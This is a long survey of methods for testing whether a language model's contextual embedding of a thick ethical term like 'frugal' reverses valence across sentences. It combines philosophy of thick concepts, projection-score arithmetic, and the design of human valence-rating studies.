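# Measuring whether a language model's representation of a thick term changes valence with context

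## Thick terms, valence and the vectors a language model gives a word

"Frugal" is usually praise for a treasurer and a complaint about a host, although it describes the same habit of spending little in both cases. A language model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and computes a new vector for the word in each sentence. The question is whether the vector for "frugal" lies on the positive side of neutral for the treasurer and on the negative side for the host, and how to measure this without picking up something else by mistake. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the whole measurement on words of this kind. Anyone who wants to do so has to combine methods from work on emotion words, on words without sentences and on whole texts.

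### Thick and thin terms

Philosophers call words such as "frugal", "generous" and "cruel" thick terms because speakers use them both to describe something and to evaluate it. Speakers use thin terms, such as "good" and "wrong", almost entirely to evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* illustrates the difference with "bad" and "selfish". Calling an act bad tells us almost nothing about what it was like, whereas an act can count as selfish only if the agent put herself ahead of others to some degree. The label "thick" comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), though R. M. Hare had drawn much the same distinction in 1952 under other names.

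Philosophers disagree about whether a thick term's evaluation is part of its meaning. Some hold that the evaluation belongs to the meaning of "cruel" as much as the reference to suffering does. Others hold that the meaning is purely descriptive and the evaluation comes from how people use the word, and they have cited as evidence words that praise in some contexts and criticize in others. Väyrynen (2011), in *Thick Concepts and Variability*, defines such variability: "brutal" is variable if "X is brutal" conveys in some contexts that X is bad in some way, and in others that X is good in some way. (The frugal host resembles an example in that paper, an Oxford college master whose main job was hospitality.) Väyrynen then argues that variability cannot settle the dispute, because accounts on both sides can explain it. Presumably a reversal of valence in a model's vectors for "frugal" could not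 settle it either, since it would be a finding about how the model represents uses of the word, which both sides could accept.

### Valence, of a word and of a use

Valence is the positive or negative character of a word, a use or a sentence. Researchers usually rate it on a scale from unpleasant to pleasant, and *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) defines a term's valence roughly as its pleasantness. The idea comes from Charles Osgood's work in the 1950s. People rated words on scales between pairs of opposites, and a few dimensions accounted for much of the variation in their ratings. Osgood called the first dimension evaluation, and *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) describes how it maps onto what later theories of emotion call valence.

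In 2013, Warriner and colleagues published a widely used set of ratings for 13,915 English lemmas, or dictionary forms. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reproduces the instructions. Raters had to report how they felt while reading each word, from 1 (happy) to 9 (unhappy), and to choose 5 if they felt completely neutral. The ratings therefore record a reader's feeling, whereas Väyrynen's notion of evaluation concerns a thing's merit or worth against some standard, and the two need not agree for every word.

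Ratings of this sort also give "frugal" a single number as a dictionary entry, which linguists call a word type. The test needs a number for each instance, meaning each appearance of the word in a text. That number should measure contextual valence, the valence a word has in a particular sentence. In one part of *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (2026), participants judged 50 English words alone and then inside a sentence, choosing positive, negative, both or neither, and the study compared each person's two judgments. The study used these 50 words because they looked diagnostic, so the results don't show how often ordinary words change valence. The design is still the right one to copy, because a model's score for "frugal" in a sentence about a host has to be checked against how people judge "frugal" in that sentence.

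### How a sentence becomes a set of vectors

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits text into tokens, each an occurrence of a word or part of a word. BERT, an early and much studied model, has a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces. Splitting tends to leave common words whole and divide rarer ones. If "frugal" is split in two, a researcher has to choose one piece's vector or average both.

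The model starts with a stored vector for each token and adds information about the token's position. At this point "frugal" has the same vector in "The treasurer is frugal" and "The host is frugal" (provided both nouns take up the same number of tokens). Any difference between the two vectors must come from the layers, the successive processing steps that revise every token's vector. The base version of BERT has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each vector; larger models can have 96 layers or more.

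Information passes between tokens by a mechanism called attention. In the simplified form that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use to teach it, a layer takes the vector x_i of the token at position i, compares it with the vectors x_j of the tokens available to it, and turns the results into weights α_ij that add up to one. The output is the weighted sum:

a_i = Σ_j α_ij x_j

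The real mechanism first transforms the vectors with learned matrices, so that a token's vector can be used one way for finding matches and another way for supplying content to its neighbours. The layer runs several such computations in parallel, adds their output to the token's existing vector, puts the result through a small further network, and adds that output as well. If a layer gives "host" a large weight when it updates "frugal", part of the information in the vector for "host" is added to the vector for "frugal", and the next layer starts from this updated vector.

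A token's contextual embedding at a given layer is the vector it has after that layer. Earlier systems such as word2vec stored a single fixed vector for each word type, so the valence of their vector for "frugal" could not reverse with context. A contextual embedding instead represents a word instance in its sentence, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) put it in a later draft of the same textbook.

Two vectors for "frugal" can differ for reasons other than meaning. In *What do you mean, BERT?*, Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019) fed the model running text two sentences at a time and examined the last layer. A word's vector there depended partly on whether the word stood in the first or the second sentence of the pair, because BERT adds one fixed vector to every token of the first sentence and another to every token of the second, and part of that addition survives to the last layer. They also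 found that 25.9% of tokens lay closer to the typical vector of some other word type than to that of their own. Words with several senses account for part of this, but it also happened with words that have only one sense. It therefore helps to keep "frugal" in the same position in every sentence, which removes at least the differences due to position.

### Encoders and decoders

The type of transformer determines how much of the sentence can affect a word's vector. In an encoder such as BERT, each token attends to the whole input, so words on both sides inform the vector. In a decoder, the design behind the large models that generate text, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention designs, describes both patterns. A decoder excludes later tokens by setting their comparison scores to minus infinity before it computes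 the attention weights, which makes their weights zero.

In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" refers to the chicken. If the last word is "wide" instead, "it" refers to the road. A decoder computes its vector for "it" before the last word is available, so the vector is the same in both sentences and at best reflects both possibilities.

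A decoder gives "frugal" exactly the same vector, at every layer, in "She is frugal, and the accounts have never looked better" and "She is frugal, and her guests go home hungry", because the sentences differ only after that word. A researcher who concluded from this pair that the word's valence had held steady would be reporting only an effect of word order. "The frugal treasurer" and "the frugal host" have the same problem, since the noun comes after the adjective. "The treasurer is frugal" and "The host is frugal" are usable because everything that distinguishes them comes before the adjective.

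A researcher who cannot rearrange a sentence can instead give the model the same text twice in a row. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026), a study of how tokens influence the vectors around them, takes this method from Leviathan and colleagues. It applies the method to four decoders, GPT2, Qwen2.5, Gemma3 and Llama3.2, and uses only the vectors from the second copy, where the whole first copy precedes each token. The study was not about valence, so a researcher would have to check whether a valence direction learned from ordinary text still works on doubled text. Using the vector at the end of the sentence would not answer the question, because that vector represents the sentence rather than "frugal".

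### The projection score

To get from a vector to a valence, one needs a valence direction: a line in the model's vector space, learned from examples, along which negative and positive items separate. The projection score is the number saying how far along that line a token lies:

s = (h − m) · v / |v|

Here h is the token's vector at some layer, v is the valence direction at that layer, pointing from negative to positive, and |v| is its length. The vector m is the zero point, which sets the score that counts as neutral. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. A researcher learns v from words or texts of known valence and also has to choose m.

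Some subtraction like this is hard to do without. Jurafsky and Martin note that in the last layer of BERT and similar models, the vectors of any two randomly chosen words tend to point in nearly the same direction. Words of every kind might well score on the same side of zero if m were not subtracted.

For example, an invented model might have vectors of three numbers instead of thousands, with v = (2, 1, 2) and m = (1, 1, 0). The length of v is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

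Suppose the vector at "frugal" in "The treasurer is frugal" is h = (2, 2, 3). Then h − m = (1, 1, 3), its dot product with v is 2 + 1 + 6 = 9, and s = 9/3 = 3.

For "The host is frugal", suppose the vector is h = (0, 2, −1). Then h − m = (−1, 1, −1), the dot product is −2 + 1 − 2 = −3, and s = −3/3 = −1.

A shift is the change in score from one context to the other, here −4, from 3 to −1. This shift is also a flip because the sign changes. If the host's score had been 1, the shift would have been −2 but not a flip, because "frugal" would have stayed positive.

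A claim that a word's valence has flipped needs more support than a claim that it has shifted. A shift is the difference between the two scores, so m cancels and only the two token vectors and the direction matter. A flip also depends on m. If the token vectors stay the same but the zero point moves to (−1, 1, −1), the scores become 5 and 1. The shift is still −4, but both scores are now positive, which removes the flip. Human raters get a neutral point from their instructions, but a vector space has none built in, so a claim that a word has flipped can be no stronger than the argument for the chosen m.

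Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, used a version of this formula to score 44,728 English words, with a direction of length one (which makes the division unnecessary) and an average of the model's vectors as m. At the best layer, the scores correlated with human valence ratings at r = 0.71, which is respectable but leaves about half the variation in the ratings unaccounted for (0.71² ≈ 0.5). Because each word appeared without a sentence, the result shows that such a direction can rank different words by pleasantness, but not whether one word moves along the direction when its use changes. The average used for centring also may not match the point people would call neutral.

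The score also ignores most of the information in the vector. If "frugal" in the treasurer sentence had the vector (3, 2, 2) instead of (2, 2, 3), its score would still be 3, because the difference is at right angles to v. This matters because models don't seem to keep all their information about sentiment along one direction. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) tested how well a probe, a simple model trained to read a property from a network's vectors, could tell positive from negative film-review sentences in the model Qwen3-4B. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.909. After the researchers removed the valence direction from the vectors and retrained the probe, it scored 0.907. The direction did carry more information about sentiment than random directions, but the probe could get nearly everything it needed from the rest of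 the vector. The test used whole sentences, but if single words behave the same way, an unchanged score is weak evidence that the evaluation in the vector is unchanged.

A score that changes with context can also mislead. The vector at "frugal" may pick up the positive or negative tone of the rest of the sentence, whatever the word is. *Entity-Centric Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019) trained models to score words for valence from BERT vectors taken with the target word masked out, so the vectors drew only on the surrounding words. The result can also depend on the choice of layer. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found valence strongly present in the early layers of Gemma-4-E4B and faint in the later ones, and roughly the reverse in Apertus-8B. The valence direction may also be unstable. The same paper recovered different directions at different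 layers and from different sets of stories, so a direction that separates positive from negative in the material used to learn it may fail to do so in the test sentences.

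## Sentences in which "frugal", "lewd", "cruel" and "considerate" seem to change sides

Since at least 1952, philosophers have collected sentences in which a thick term seems to change valence, and these are a natural source of test material. The best-known examples come from R. M. Hare, Simon Blackburn, Jonathan Dancy and Matti Eklund. These writers wanted to know where the evaluation in a thick term comes from, not how to measure it, and most of their sentences need rewriting before they can be used to test a language model.

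### The Variability Argument

Väyrynen (2011) sets out the argument that people have built on such sentences:

1. Variability Claim: thick terms vary in valence from one context to another.
2. Link Claim: if they vary in this way, the evaluations that people convey with them do not belong to their meanings.
3. Therefore these evaluations do not belong to the meanings. They belong to pragmatics, that is, to what speakers do with words.

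The Link Claim is based on the idea that a word's meaning stays the same across its literal uses in normal contexts. Calling someone a bachelor implies that he is eligible to marry, whatever the conversation is about. If "generous" meant something good in the same way, calling people generous should praise them in every conversation.

Under the Variability Claim, a term can have a usual valence and still vary, but the unusual valence must come from literal use and through the same kind of mechanism as the usual one. Someone might call a contestant deceitful and suggest that this is good, because deceit helps to win a reality TV show. This example does not count if "deceitful" conveys something bad through its meaning and something good only as a hint that hearers work out. Uses with no evaluation do not count either. For example, a historian who reports that a regime's cruel practices provoked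 a rebellion may be classifying the practices without judging them.

### "Too tidy" and "not lewd enough"

Hare observed that "tidy" and "industrious" are normally used to praise, but we can say "too tidy" or "too industrious" without irony, and the words then seem to be criticisms. Blackburn imagined people worrying that this year's carnival was not lewd enough, where "lewd", normally a criticism, seems to name something desirable.

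Väyrynen's reply draws on the standard linguistic analysis of "too" and "enough". An adjective such as "loud" or "lewd" places things on a scale, and the context sets the highest and lowest degrees that are acceptable for some purpose. Write d(x) for the degree to which x is lewd, θ for the degree at which things start to count as lewd, and min and max for the limits that the purpose sets:

x is lewd: d(x) ≥ θ

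x is too lewd: d(x) > max

x is not lewd enough: d(x) < min

(With a word like "young", "too" works in the other direction on the scale of age: someone too young falls below the lower limit.)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that anything scoring 4 or more for lewdness counts as lewd, that the carnival scores 6, and that a carnival needs 8 to serve its purpose of letting people break the rules for a day. The carnival is then both lewd and not lewd enough, without contradiction. Complaining that it was not lewd enough means only that it fell short of 8, which doesn't imply that lewdness itself is good. Someone who disapproves of lewdness could make the same complaint, as long as she accepts that carnivals serve a purpose.

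Someone can have too much of a good quality because "too" brings in a different standard from the one for having the quality. In Väyrynen's example, a commander finds a soldier too courageous for a camouflage mission that suits cowards, and picks him for the real mission because he is so courageous. The argument from "too" would also show that thin terms vary in valence, which is more than its defenders want. A wine can be too good to cook with, and Satan can find his own work not bad enough. Hare, who treated "good" as primarily evaluative, could not have accepted that its valence varies.

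A low score at "tidy" in "Her desk is too tidy" would probably be weak evidence about "tidy" itself, because "too" often introduces a complaint and any transformer can use it when computing the vector for the adjective that follows. We can check this with thin terms. If the score at "good" drops as far after "too" as the score at "tidy" does, "too" probably causes the drop. "Enough" causes a different problem because it follows the adjective, so a decoder's vector for "lewd" cannot reflect it.

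### Examples without "too" or "enough"

Four other examples avoid these modifiers. Eklund's speaker enjoyed the carnival but says, "It just wasn't lewd. I hope it'll be lewd next year." Blackburn recalls a master of his college whose job was mainly to be hospitable, and whom people "condemned as frugal". Dancy writes that "wiping a sweaty torturer's brow can be considerate" without being any better for it. Hare imagines someone saying, "Yes, cruel certainly, but that's just what made it such fun."

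Väyrynen separates whether these speakers are right from whether their sentences make sense. Perhaps every considerate act is at least slightly better for being considerate, but someone who believes that can still understand a person who denies it. Only the second question matters here, so anyone collecting human ratings should ask raters what the speaker conveys, not whether they agree.

Dancy's example may also fall short of a reversal, since "considerate" might be neutral there rather than negative. *When evaluation changes* (Cepollaro 2017) distinguishes suspending an evaluation from reversing it. Suspension would presumably lower the projection score of "considerate" to near zero without making it clearly negative.

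In Väyrynen's version of Blackburn's example, the master is called Tweedy. Someone discussing his performance as master says "Tweedy is frugal", and a colleague replies, "Yes, but the claret is abundant and fine." The colleague may be agreeing that Tweedy is frugal while rejecting the criticism. In another version, the colleague says "Yes" and complains that the claret has got worse and there isn't enough of it, which accepts both the description and the criticism. An explanation of the Tweedy case therefore has to allow for people who accept the description but reject the criticism.

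### Three explanations

On the pragmatic view, "frugal" means only something like "sparing with money", and hearers work out the praise or blame from what everyone in the conversation takes for granted. "Strenuous" works this way, since people can use it to recommend a walk or to warn others off it. If everyone assumes that a master should entertain generously, "Tweedy is frugal" sounds like criticism, and the colleague who praises the claret is rejecting an implication of a true remark. Defenders of this view can treat Hare's and Dancy's sentences as literal.

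Ordinary uses are harder to explain if hearers merely infer the evaluation. A speaker should then be able to take it back, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it sounds wrong to call an act courageous and add that it was not good in any way. Väyrynen (2012), in *Thick Concepts*, defends a pragmatic view on which the evaluations are implications that speakers can set aside in suitable circumstances. In a later version of his view, described in the encyclopedia, the evaluation is part of the default interpretation because everybody knows how people normally use the word. Speakers can't simply cancel it, but they can set it aside less directly, as Eklund's speaker does.

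Cepollaro (2018), in *Negative or Positive?*, objects that context cannot determine valence. Suppose "courageous" and "reckless" both describe a willingness to do something dangerous. One person calls an act courageous and another replies that it was reckless. They share a context and agree on the facts, but any listener knows which of them approves. Cepollaro concludes that the words themselves carry the evaluations. This is a good objection to the view that context alone determines valence, but it seems weaker against Väyrynen's view, since two words could share a description and still have different default interpretations.

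Semantic invariantists hold the opposite view, that "frugal" has a positive meaning whenever people use it literally, and that a speaker who criticises Tweedy with it means something the word does not. They can easily explain why "courageous and not good in any way" sounds wrong, because they take it to be a contradiction. *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?* (Kyle 2013) defends the underlying claim that many thick concepts entail an evaluation.

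Väyrynen suggests a version of invariantism that doesn't require Tweedy's critics to be ironic. Perhaps "frugal" praises people only as people. Tweedy's critics can then think him a worse master without thinking him a worse person, since the same habits can make him good in one respect and bad in the other. Calling it good to wipe the torturer's brow may be true but misleading, because the act's small merit matters so much less than the evil it assists.

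Cepollaro's 2017 paper explains reversed uses as echoes, in which speakers evoke the usual evaluation to distance themselves from it, as people do in irony. The 2018 paper applies this to an example from a corpus of American English, in which a man receives a quick kiss on the cheek and remarks, "That was a little chaste." If reversed uses depend on the usual one in this way, they are not evidence against a systematic link between the word and its evaluation. The account fits the kiss example well but fits Tweedy less well, because the speaker would have to be mocking thrift, and someone can criticize his dinners without doing that.

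Semantic contextualists accept that a thick term's valence changes with context, but they still treat valence as part of the term's meaning. The word "I" has one meaning but refers to whoever is speaking. Similarly, the meaning of "frugal" could be a rule that yields praise in some contexts and criticism in others, which would make the Link Claim false. Dancy holds a view of this kind, on which understanding a thick term involves knowing the range of attitudes that go with it.

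In *Thick Evaluation*, Kirchin (2017) argues for a similar idea, which he calls "evaluative flexibility", that a single concept covers positive, negative and neutral stances. We may praise one poem for its elegance and condemn another for the same quality because its subject called for raw and earthy words. Kirchin thinks that positing two concepts, one for praising and one for condemning, would multiply concepts needlessly, because we easily recognise the elegance in both poems.

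The example of Tweedy's claret is a little awkward for contextualists. If "Tweedy is frugal" meant in part that he was bad in some way, we might expect a colleague who rejected the criticism to answer "No". But Väyrynen allows that the colleague could use "Yes, but" to accept the description and deny the criticism, so the example does not refute contextualism.

Only the pragmatic view supports the argument's conclusion. Invariantists deny the Variability Claim, and contextualists accept it but deny the Link Claim. Väyrynen concluded in 2011 that variability alone cannot decide between these views. His revised encyclopedia entry (Väyrynen 2025) still treats variability as compatible with evaluation being part of meaning. He expected disagreements between speakers to be better evidence, for example when two people call an act brutal and only one infers that it was bad. Cepollaro's objection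 about "courageous" and "reckless" also relies on a disagreement rather than a reversal.

### What a flip in the vectors could show

None of these philosophers was writing about language models, so any prediction about vectors is an inference. Taken at face value, the pragmatic view suggests that the score at "frugal" should be much the same in every context, and that the praise or blame should appear in other tokens' vectors. Invariantism suggests that the score should stay positive even when the word describes a host. Contextualism suggests that the score should change sign with context, so a measured change of sign would look like evidence for contextualism.

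But nothing in a transformer's design keeps the meaning of a word separate from what a speaker conveys by using it. Models learn by predicting words, and representing the fact that someone is criticising Tweedy helps with prediction whether the criticism comes from the meaning of "frugal" or from an inference about colleges. Both kinds of information could end up in the vector at "frugal", and the projection score would add them together.

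The invented scores from the previous section, 3 for the treasurer and −1 for the host, show the difficulty. Let a be the contribution of a fixed word meaning, and let b_T and b_H be the contributions of the two contexts:

a + b_T = 3

a + b_H = −1

These are two equations with three unknowns, so a can take any value. If a = 0, the word contributes no valence and the contexts contribute 3 and −1, as on the pragmatic view. If a = 3, the word is always positive and the host's context contributes −4, which fits the invariantist view. A contextualist would let a vary, so that the word itself contributes 3 in one sentence and −1 in the other, which gives the same scores as the other two views.

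A flip in the score would not establish even the Variability Claim, which requires both valences to arise through the same kind of mechanism, because a score does not show the mechanism. A steady score would not refute contextualism either, because the model may have failed to capture what the context implies, or the valence direction may have failed to detect the change.

### Which sentences to use

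The philosophers' examples work well for their own purpose, but each has a feature that would make a score hard to interpret.

| Example | Problem for a measurement |
|---|---|
| Hare's "too tidy" | "Too" supplies the complaint |
| Blackburn's carnival that was not lewd enough | The complaint is about falling short of a purpose, and the word follows "not" |
| Eklund's "It just wasn't lewd" | The word follows a negation, in a passage that opens by calling the carnival fun |
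| Blackburn's "condemned as frugal" | "Condemned" gives the verdict before the word appears, and the verdict is someone else's |
| Dancy's "can be considerate" | "Torturer" is a strongly negative word, and "can be" stops short of calling any particular act considerate |
| Hare's "Yes, cruel certainly" | "Fun" comes after "cruel", where a decoder cannot use it |

These problems, together with the conditions on the Variability Claim, suggest four rules:

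1. Use the bare predicate, as in "He is frugal", without "too", "enough", a negation or "can be".
2. Use the word literally. The description should be true of the person or act, and readers should hear no mockery. The rule can't exclude every use that some philosopher calls non-literal, because some invariantists would put the reversals themselves in that class.
3. Make the evaluation the speaker's own. This excludes reports of other people's verdicts and the historian's neutral use of "cruel", although neutral uses could serve as a comparison.
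4. Keep the conduct the same in both contexts. Väyrynen points out that "frugal" might measure different kinds of spending in different conversations, much as "smart" can mean book smart or street smart. A treasurer's frugality concerns the accounts and a host's concerns the dinners, so a change in score between them could reflect a change in the description.

The encyclopedia reports survey studies by Willemsen and Reuter in which people found it easier to cancel the evaluation of positive thick terms, such as "friendly", than of negative ones, such as "rude". "Frugal" and "considerate" may well also change valence more readily than "cruel" and "lewd", although cancelling an evaluation is not the same as reversing it. A test that used only "frugal" could therefore make thick terms look more variable than they are.

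In a pair that follows the rules, the first version might be "Tweedy spends little on college dinners. His job is to balance the accounts. He is frugal." The second version changes the middle sentence to "His job is to entertain the guests." Tweedy's conduct is the same in both, and the only difference comes before "frugal". We expect the second version to read as criticism, but "entertain" and "guests" are fairly pleasant words, so their tone alone should not lower its score. Human raters would need to check whether readers do take it as criticism.

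## Human ratings of the same word with and without a sentence

To test a model on the two Tweedy passages, a researcher needs to know how people judge "frugal" in each of them. Published ratings of single words are a poor substitute. Delatorre, Salguero and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Context on Affective Norms*, found that a standard set of such ratings did not seem to predict people's responses well when the words appeared in certain contexts, such as a suspenseful one. Two studies from 2026 had people rate the same words both alone and in sentences. They give some idea of how much context changes human judgments and how many raters are needed to measure the change.

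### How often readers changed their answer

The closer of the two is Emily Öhman and Saif Mohammad's 50-word study in *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*. Each word appeared once alone and once in each of two sentences, for a total of 150 trials. Participants first marked the emotions they associated with the word by placing up to eight points on a wheel. A point's angle showed the kind of emotion, and its distance from the centre showed the strength. Participants then chose Positive, Negative, Both or Neither. They always judged a word alone before seeing it in a sentence, with at least eight other trials in between.

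Of the 35 people assigned to this version of the task, 29 provided at least one usable pair, meaning a judgment of a word in a sentence and the same person's earlier judgment of that word alone. There were 1,617 pairs, and the chosen label changed in 56.8% of them. The rate depended on how the sentences differed:

| Type of context | What the sentences varied | Words | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
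| Event-dependent | The situation around the word | 6 | 68.8% |
| Sense disambiguation | Which of the word's meanings applied | 13 | 66.9% |
| Evaluative reframing | How the sentence appraised the thing or situation | 17 | 62.4% |
| Register | Conventional or colloquial usage | 2 | 55.2% |
| Mixed affect | Positive and negative associations together | 8 | 44.5% |
| Stability control | Nothing meant to alter the reading | 4 | 19.9% |

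Evaluative reframing is the most relevant type for thick terms because the word's valence changes while its descriptive meaning stays the same. "Frugal" describes the same habit in the treasurer and the host, whereas a word with two unrelated meanings can be pleasant in one and unpleasant in the other.

The control rate is the baseline because people sometimes change their answers even when nothing relevant has changed. They reconsider, or they judge a borderline word differently the second time. If one answer in five changes for such reasons, the 62.4% for evaluative reframing is about 42 points above what we should expect from inconsistency alone. Raters also saw each control after its isolated version, so the control rate should include any general effect of seeing a word for the second time.

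Still, 19.9% is a shaky baseline because it comes from only four words, and people may have had settled views about them. Someone who is torn about a word will probably answer less consistently than someone judging "murder", so the right baseline for ambivalent words could be higher. A better control would show some participants the same word in the same sentence twice.

The wheel was less useful than the four-way choice for detecting whether a word such as "frugal" had changed valence. The emotion that a participant marked most strongly moved to a different sector in 72.0% of pairs for the manipulated words, but also in 55.3% of pairs for the controls.

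### When a changed label is a reversal

With four labels, twelve changes from one label to another are possible, and only two of them are between Positive and Negative. Many of the changes in this study were from Both to another label. Participants chose Both for 23.2% of isolated words but only 8.9% of words in sentences. When someone had labelled an isolated word Both, the label in the sentence was Positive 39.2% of the time, Negative 34.9% and Both only 13.9%.

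These figures allow a rough upper limit on reversals. If 23.2% of pairs began at Both and 86.1% of those changed, they account for 20 of the 56.8 percentage points. Changes into Both account for about 6 more. That leaves at most 31% of pairs that could have gone from Positive to Negative or back, and this still includes every change to or from Neither. (The calculation assumes that the percentages for judgments also hold for pairs.)

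However, the test for thick terms compares two sentences with each other, not a sentence with an isolated word. Suppose a reader labels "frugal" Both on its own, Positive in the sentence about the treasurer and Negative in the one about the host. Neither sentence reverses the isolated word's valence, but the word has opposite valences in the two sentences. Another reader might label it Neither on its own and Positive in both sentences, which counts as two changes of label even though the word's valence is the same in both. So the switch rate could overestimate or underestimate how often a word's valence differs between two sentences.

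The sample also limits what we can conclude. Öhman and Mohammad chose words that looked sensitive to context and recruited students from a course one of them taught. Only eight of these students finished all 150 trials.

In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) avoided the fixed order by showing each person only one version of an item. They recruited 921 people to rate, from 0 to 6, how strongly a word had some property when it appeared either alone or in a sentence. A language model had written one sentence to lower the rating and another to raise it. For the pleasantness of "fireworks", the lowering sentence described loud fireworks startling a baby, and the raising sentence described a joyful Fourth of July. The average rating was 2.67 in the lowering sentences, 3.23 without a sentence and 4.23 in the raising sentences.

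Those averages cover 54 properties, from loudness to pleasantness, so they don't measure valence alone. But the properties include "pleasant" and "unpleasant", and the researchers drew their words from a pool of 144 that includes the thick terms "friendly" and "aggressive". Kolling and colleagues plan to release the ratings, and it would be worth checking whether people rated those two words on those two properties.

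### Disagreement between raters

When people disagree about a word's valence, they may be imagining different contexts. An early sign of this came from a 2016 study of verbs, in which Rashkin and colleagues asked people whether the writer of a short sentence seemed to view its subject and its object positively or negatively. Each verb appeared in several sentences, and each sentence received five answers. The sentences for "deserves" included a hero who deserves appellation, a student who deserves an opportunity and a boy who deserves punishment.

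*Contextual Affective Analysis* (Field, Bhat and Tsvetkov, 2019) reanalysed the answers using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Pooling all 15 answers about a verb gave an alpha of 0.28 for the writer's view of the subject and 0.20 for the writer's view of the object. Treating each sentence as a separate item raised these to 0.40 and 0.34. Some of the apparent disagreement about "deserves" therefore came from the difference between the sentence about the hero and the one about the boy. Agreement of 0.40 is still low, so context explains only part of the disagreement.

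They also predicted the answers from the vector at the verb, using ELMo, an early model that produced contextual embeddings. Predicting a separate value for each sentence worked slightly better than predicting one value per verb. For the writer's view of the subject, it raised F1, a measure of classification accuracy, from 51.4 to 52.8 out of 100. This is fairly close to the test for thick terms, but the answers concerned the people in the sentence rather than the verb, and the word "punishment" could have lowered them with any verb.

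Disagreement about isolated words can help researchers find good candidates. In *Does Variation in Lexical Sentiment Scores Reflect Emotional Polysemy and Ambivalence?*, Baumann (2026) asked 49 German speakers to rate how negative or positive they found 117 words shown without a sentence. They then picked out the words that could have both a positive and a negative meaning. Baumann calculated an ambivalence score for each word from the spread of its ratings, and lowered the score if the average rating was far from neutral. Words with higher scores tended to be picked out by more people. This was also true of scores calculated from 16 published sentiment dictionaries.

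Baumann also tried to measure ambivalence from text by drawing 50 sentences containing each word from a corpus and scoring them with a sentiment classifier. The spread of these scores had no detectable relation to people's judgments of ambivalence. Baumann suggests that such models may give too much weight to a word's most frequent uses, while people can easily think of a rare one. Baumann also acknowledges that the classifier may have been inaccurate. I suspect that scoring whole sentences also contributed, since a sentence can be positive for reasons unrelated to the word.

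People called two kinds of words ambivalent. *Scharf* can describe a dangerous blade or an attractive person, so its two valences belong to different meanings. *Pflicht* ("duty") names one thing that has good and bad sides. "Frugal" is more like *Pflicht*, and a researcher choosing words for the test should probably look for others like it.

An average near the middle of the scale may mean that all the raters found the word neutral, that they all found it mixed, or that half read it as praise and half as criticism. Researchers should therefore look at the individual ratings before treating such a word as neutral.

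### What to ask the raters

People told only to label a sentence positive, negative or neutral often don't know which aspect of it to judge, and they answer inconsistently. In *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation*, Mohammad (2016) recommends separate questions about the speaker's emotional state, the speaker's attitude to the sentence's topic, and how most people regard that topic. For example, a politician who tweets about a rival's past misconduct may be happy while expressing a negative opinion of the rival.

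The answers can come apart in a single sentence about a frugal host: "I'm delighted that the host of our rivals' dinner is frugal." These are the answers we might expect, though nobody has collected them:

| Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| What is the overall tone of the sentence? | Positive |
| What mood is the speaker in? | Positive |
| What does the speaker think of the man as a host? | Negative |
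| How do most people regard spending little? | Mixed, or mildly positive |
| Does "frugal" convey something good or bad about him here? | Something bad |

A negative model score at "frugal" would match the last answer but not the first. If the researcher had asked raters only about the sentence, that score would look like a mistake.

The target of the attitude also has to be clear. In Mohammad's example, "Glad to see Hillary's lies being exposed", the speaker approves of the exposure and disapproves of the lies. Here, the speaker is pleased about the host's frugality because it makes him a bad host. The speaker's attitude to the host can also differ from the valence of the word. Someone who says "As a host he is frugal, but I adore him" uses "frugal" as a criticism but still likes him.

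*Using AI to replicate human experimental results* (2025) compared ten verbs of motion in literal and metaphorical sentences, such as birds flying by and months flying by. Its 46 participants rated the emotional tone of the whole sentence, so a difference between the literal and metaphorical ratings could come from "flew" or equally from how people feel about birds and about the passing of time.

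The instructions in *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* are a better example to follow. They told participants to rate the highlighted word as it was used in the sentence, and warned that a word could be positive in a negative sentence. They also told participants to choose Both only for words with real positive and negative associations, not when they were merely unsure.

But the instructions asked for emotional associations, including feelings that a word merely evokes, as "home" may evoke warmth. A reader might associate "frugal" with careful housekeeping while understanding perfectly well that the speaker meant it as a criticism. (Whether ratings of feeling capture evaluation at all is a separate problem.) For thick terms, a more direct question would be:

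"In this passage, does the speaker use 'frugal' to convey something good about Tweedy, something bad, both, or neither?"

A follow-up question could ask raters to score the word from −3 (bad) to 3 (good), so that their ratings can be compared with a model's scores. Raters should also be told, as in Mohammad's guide, that it doesn't matter whether they agree with the speaker.

### How rater reliability limits the correlation

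Even with a good question, ratings contain noise, and this limits how well any model can match them. Suppose several people rate each sentence and the researcher takes the average. The reliability of these averages, R, is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between sentences. The correlation between the averages and a model's scores is then roughly:

r_observed = r_true × √(R_human × R_model)

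Here r_true is the correlation we would see if neither measurement contained noise. It cannot exceed 1, so the square root is a ceiling on the observed correlation. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses this ceiling for image models and estimates R_model by training the same model several times and correlating the predictions from different runs.

Setting R_model to 1 is natural because a projection score is always the same for a given sentence, layer, direction and zero point. But the direction depends on the examples used to learn it, so a researcher could learn it again from other examples and see how closely the two sets of scores agree.

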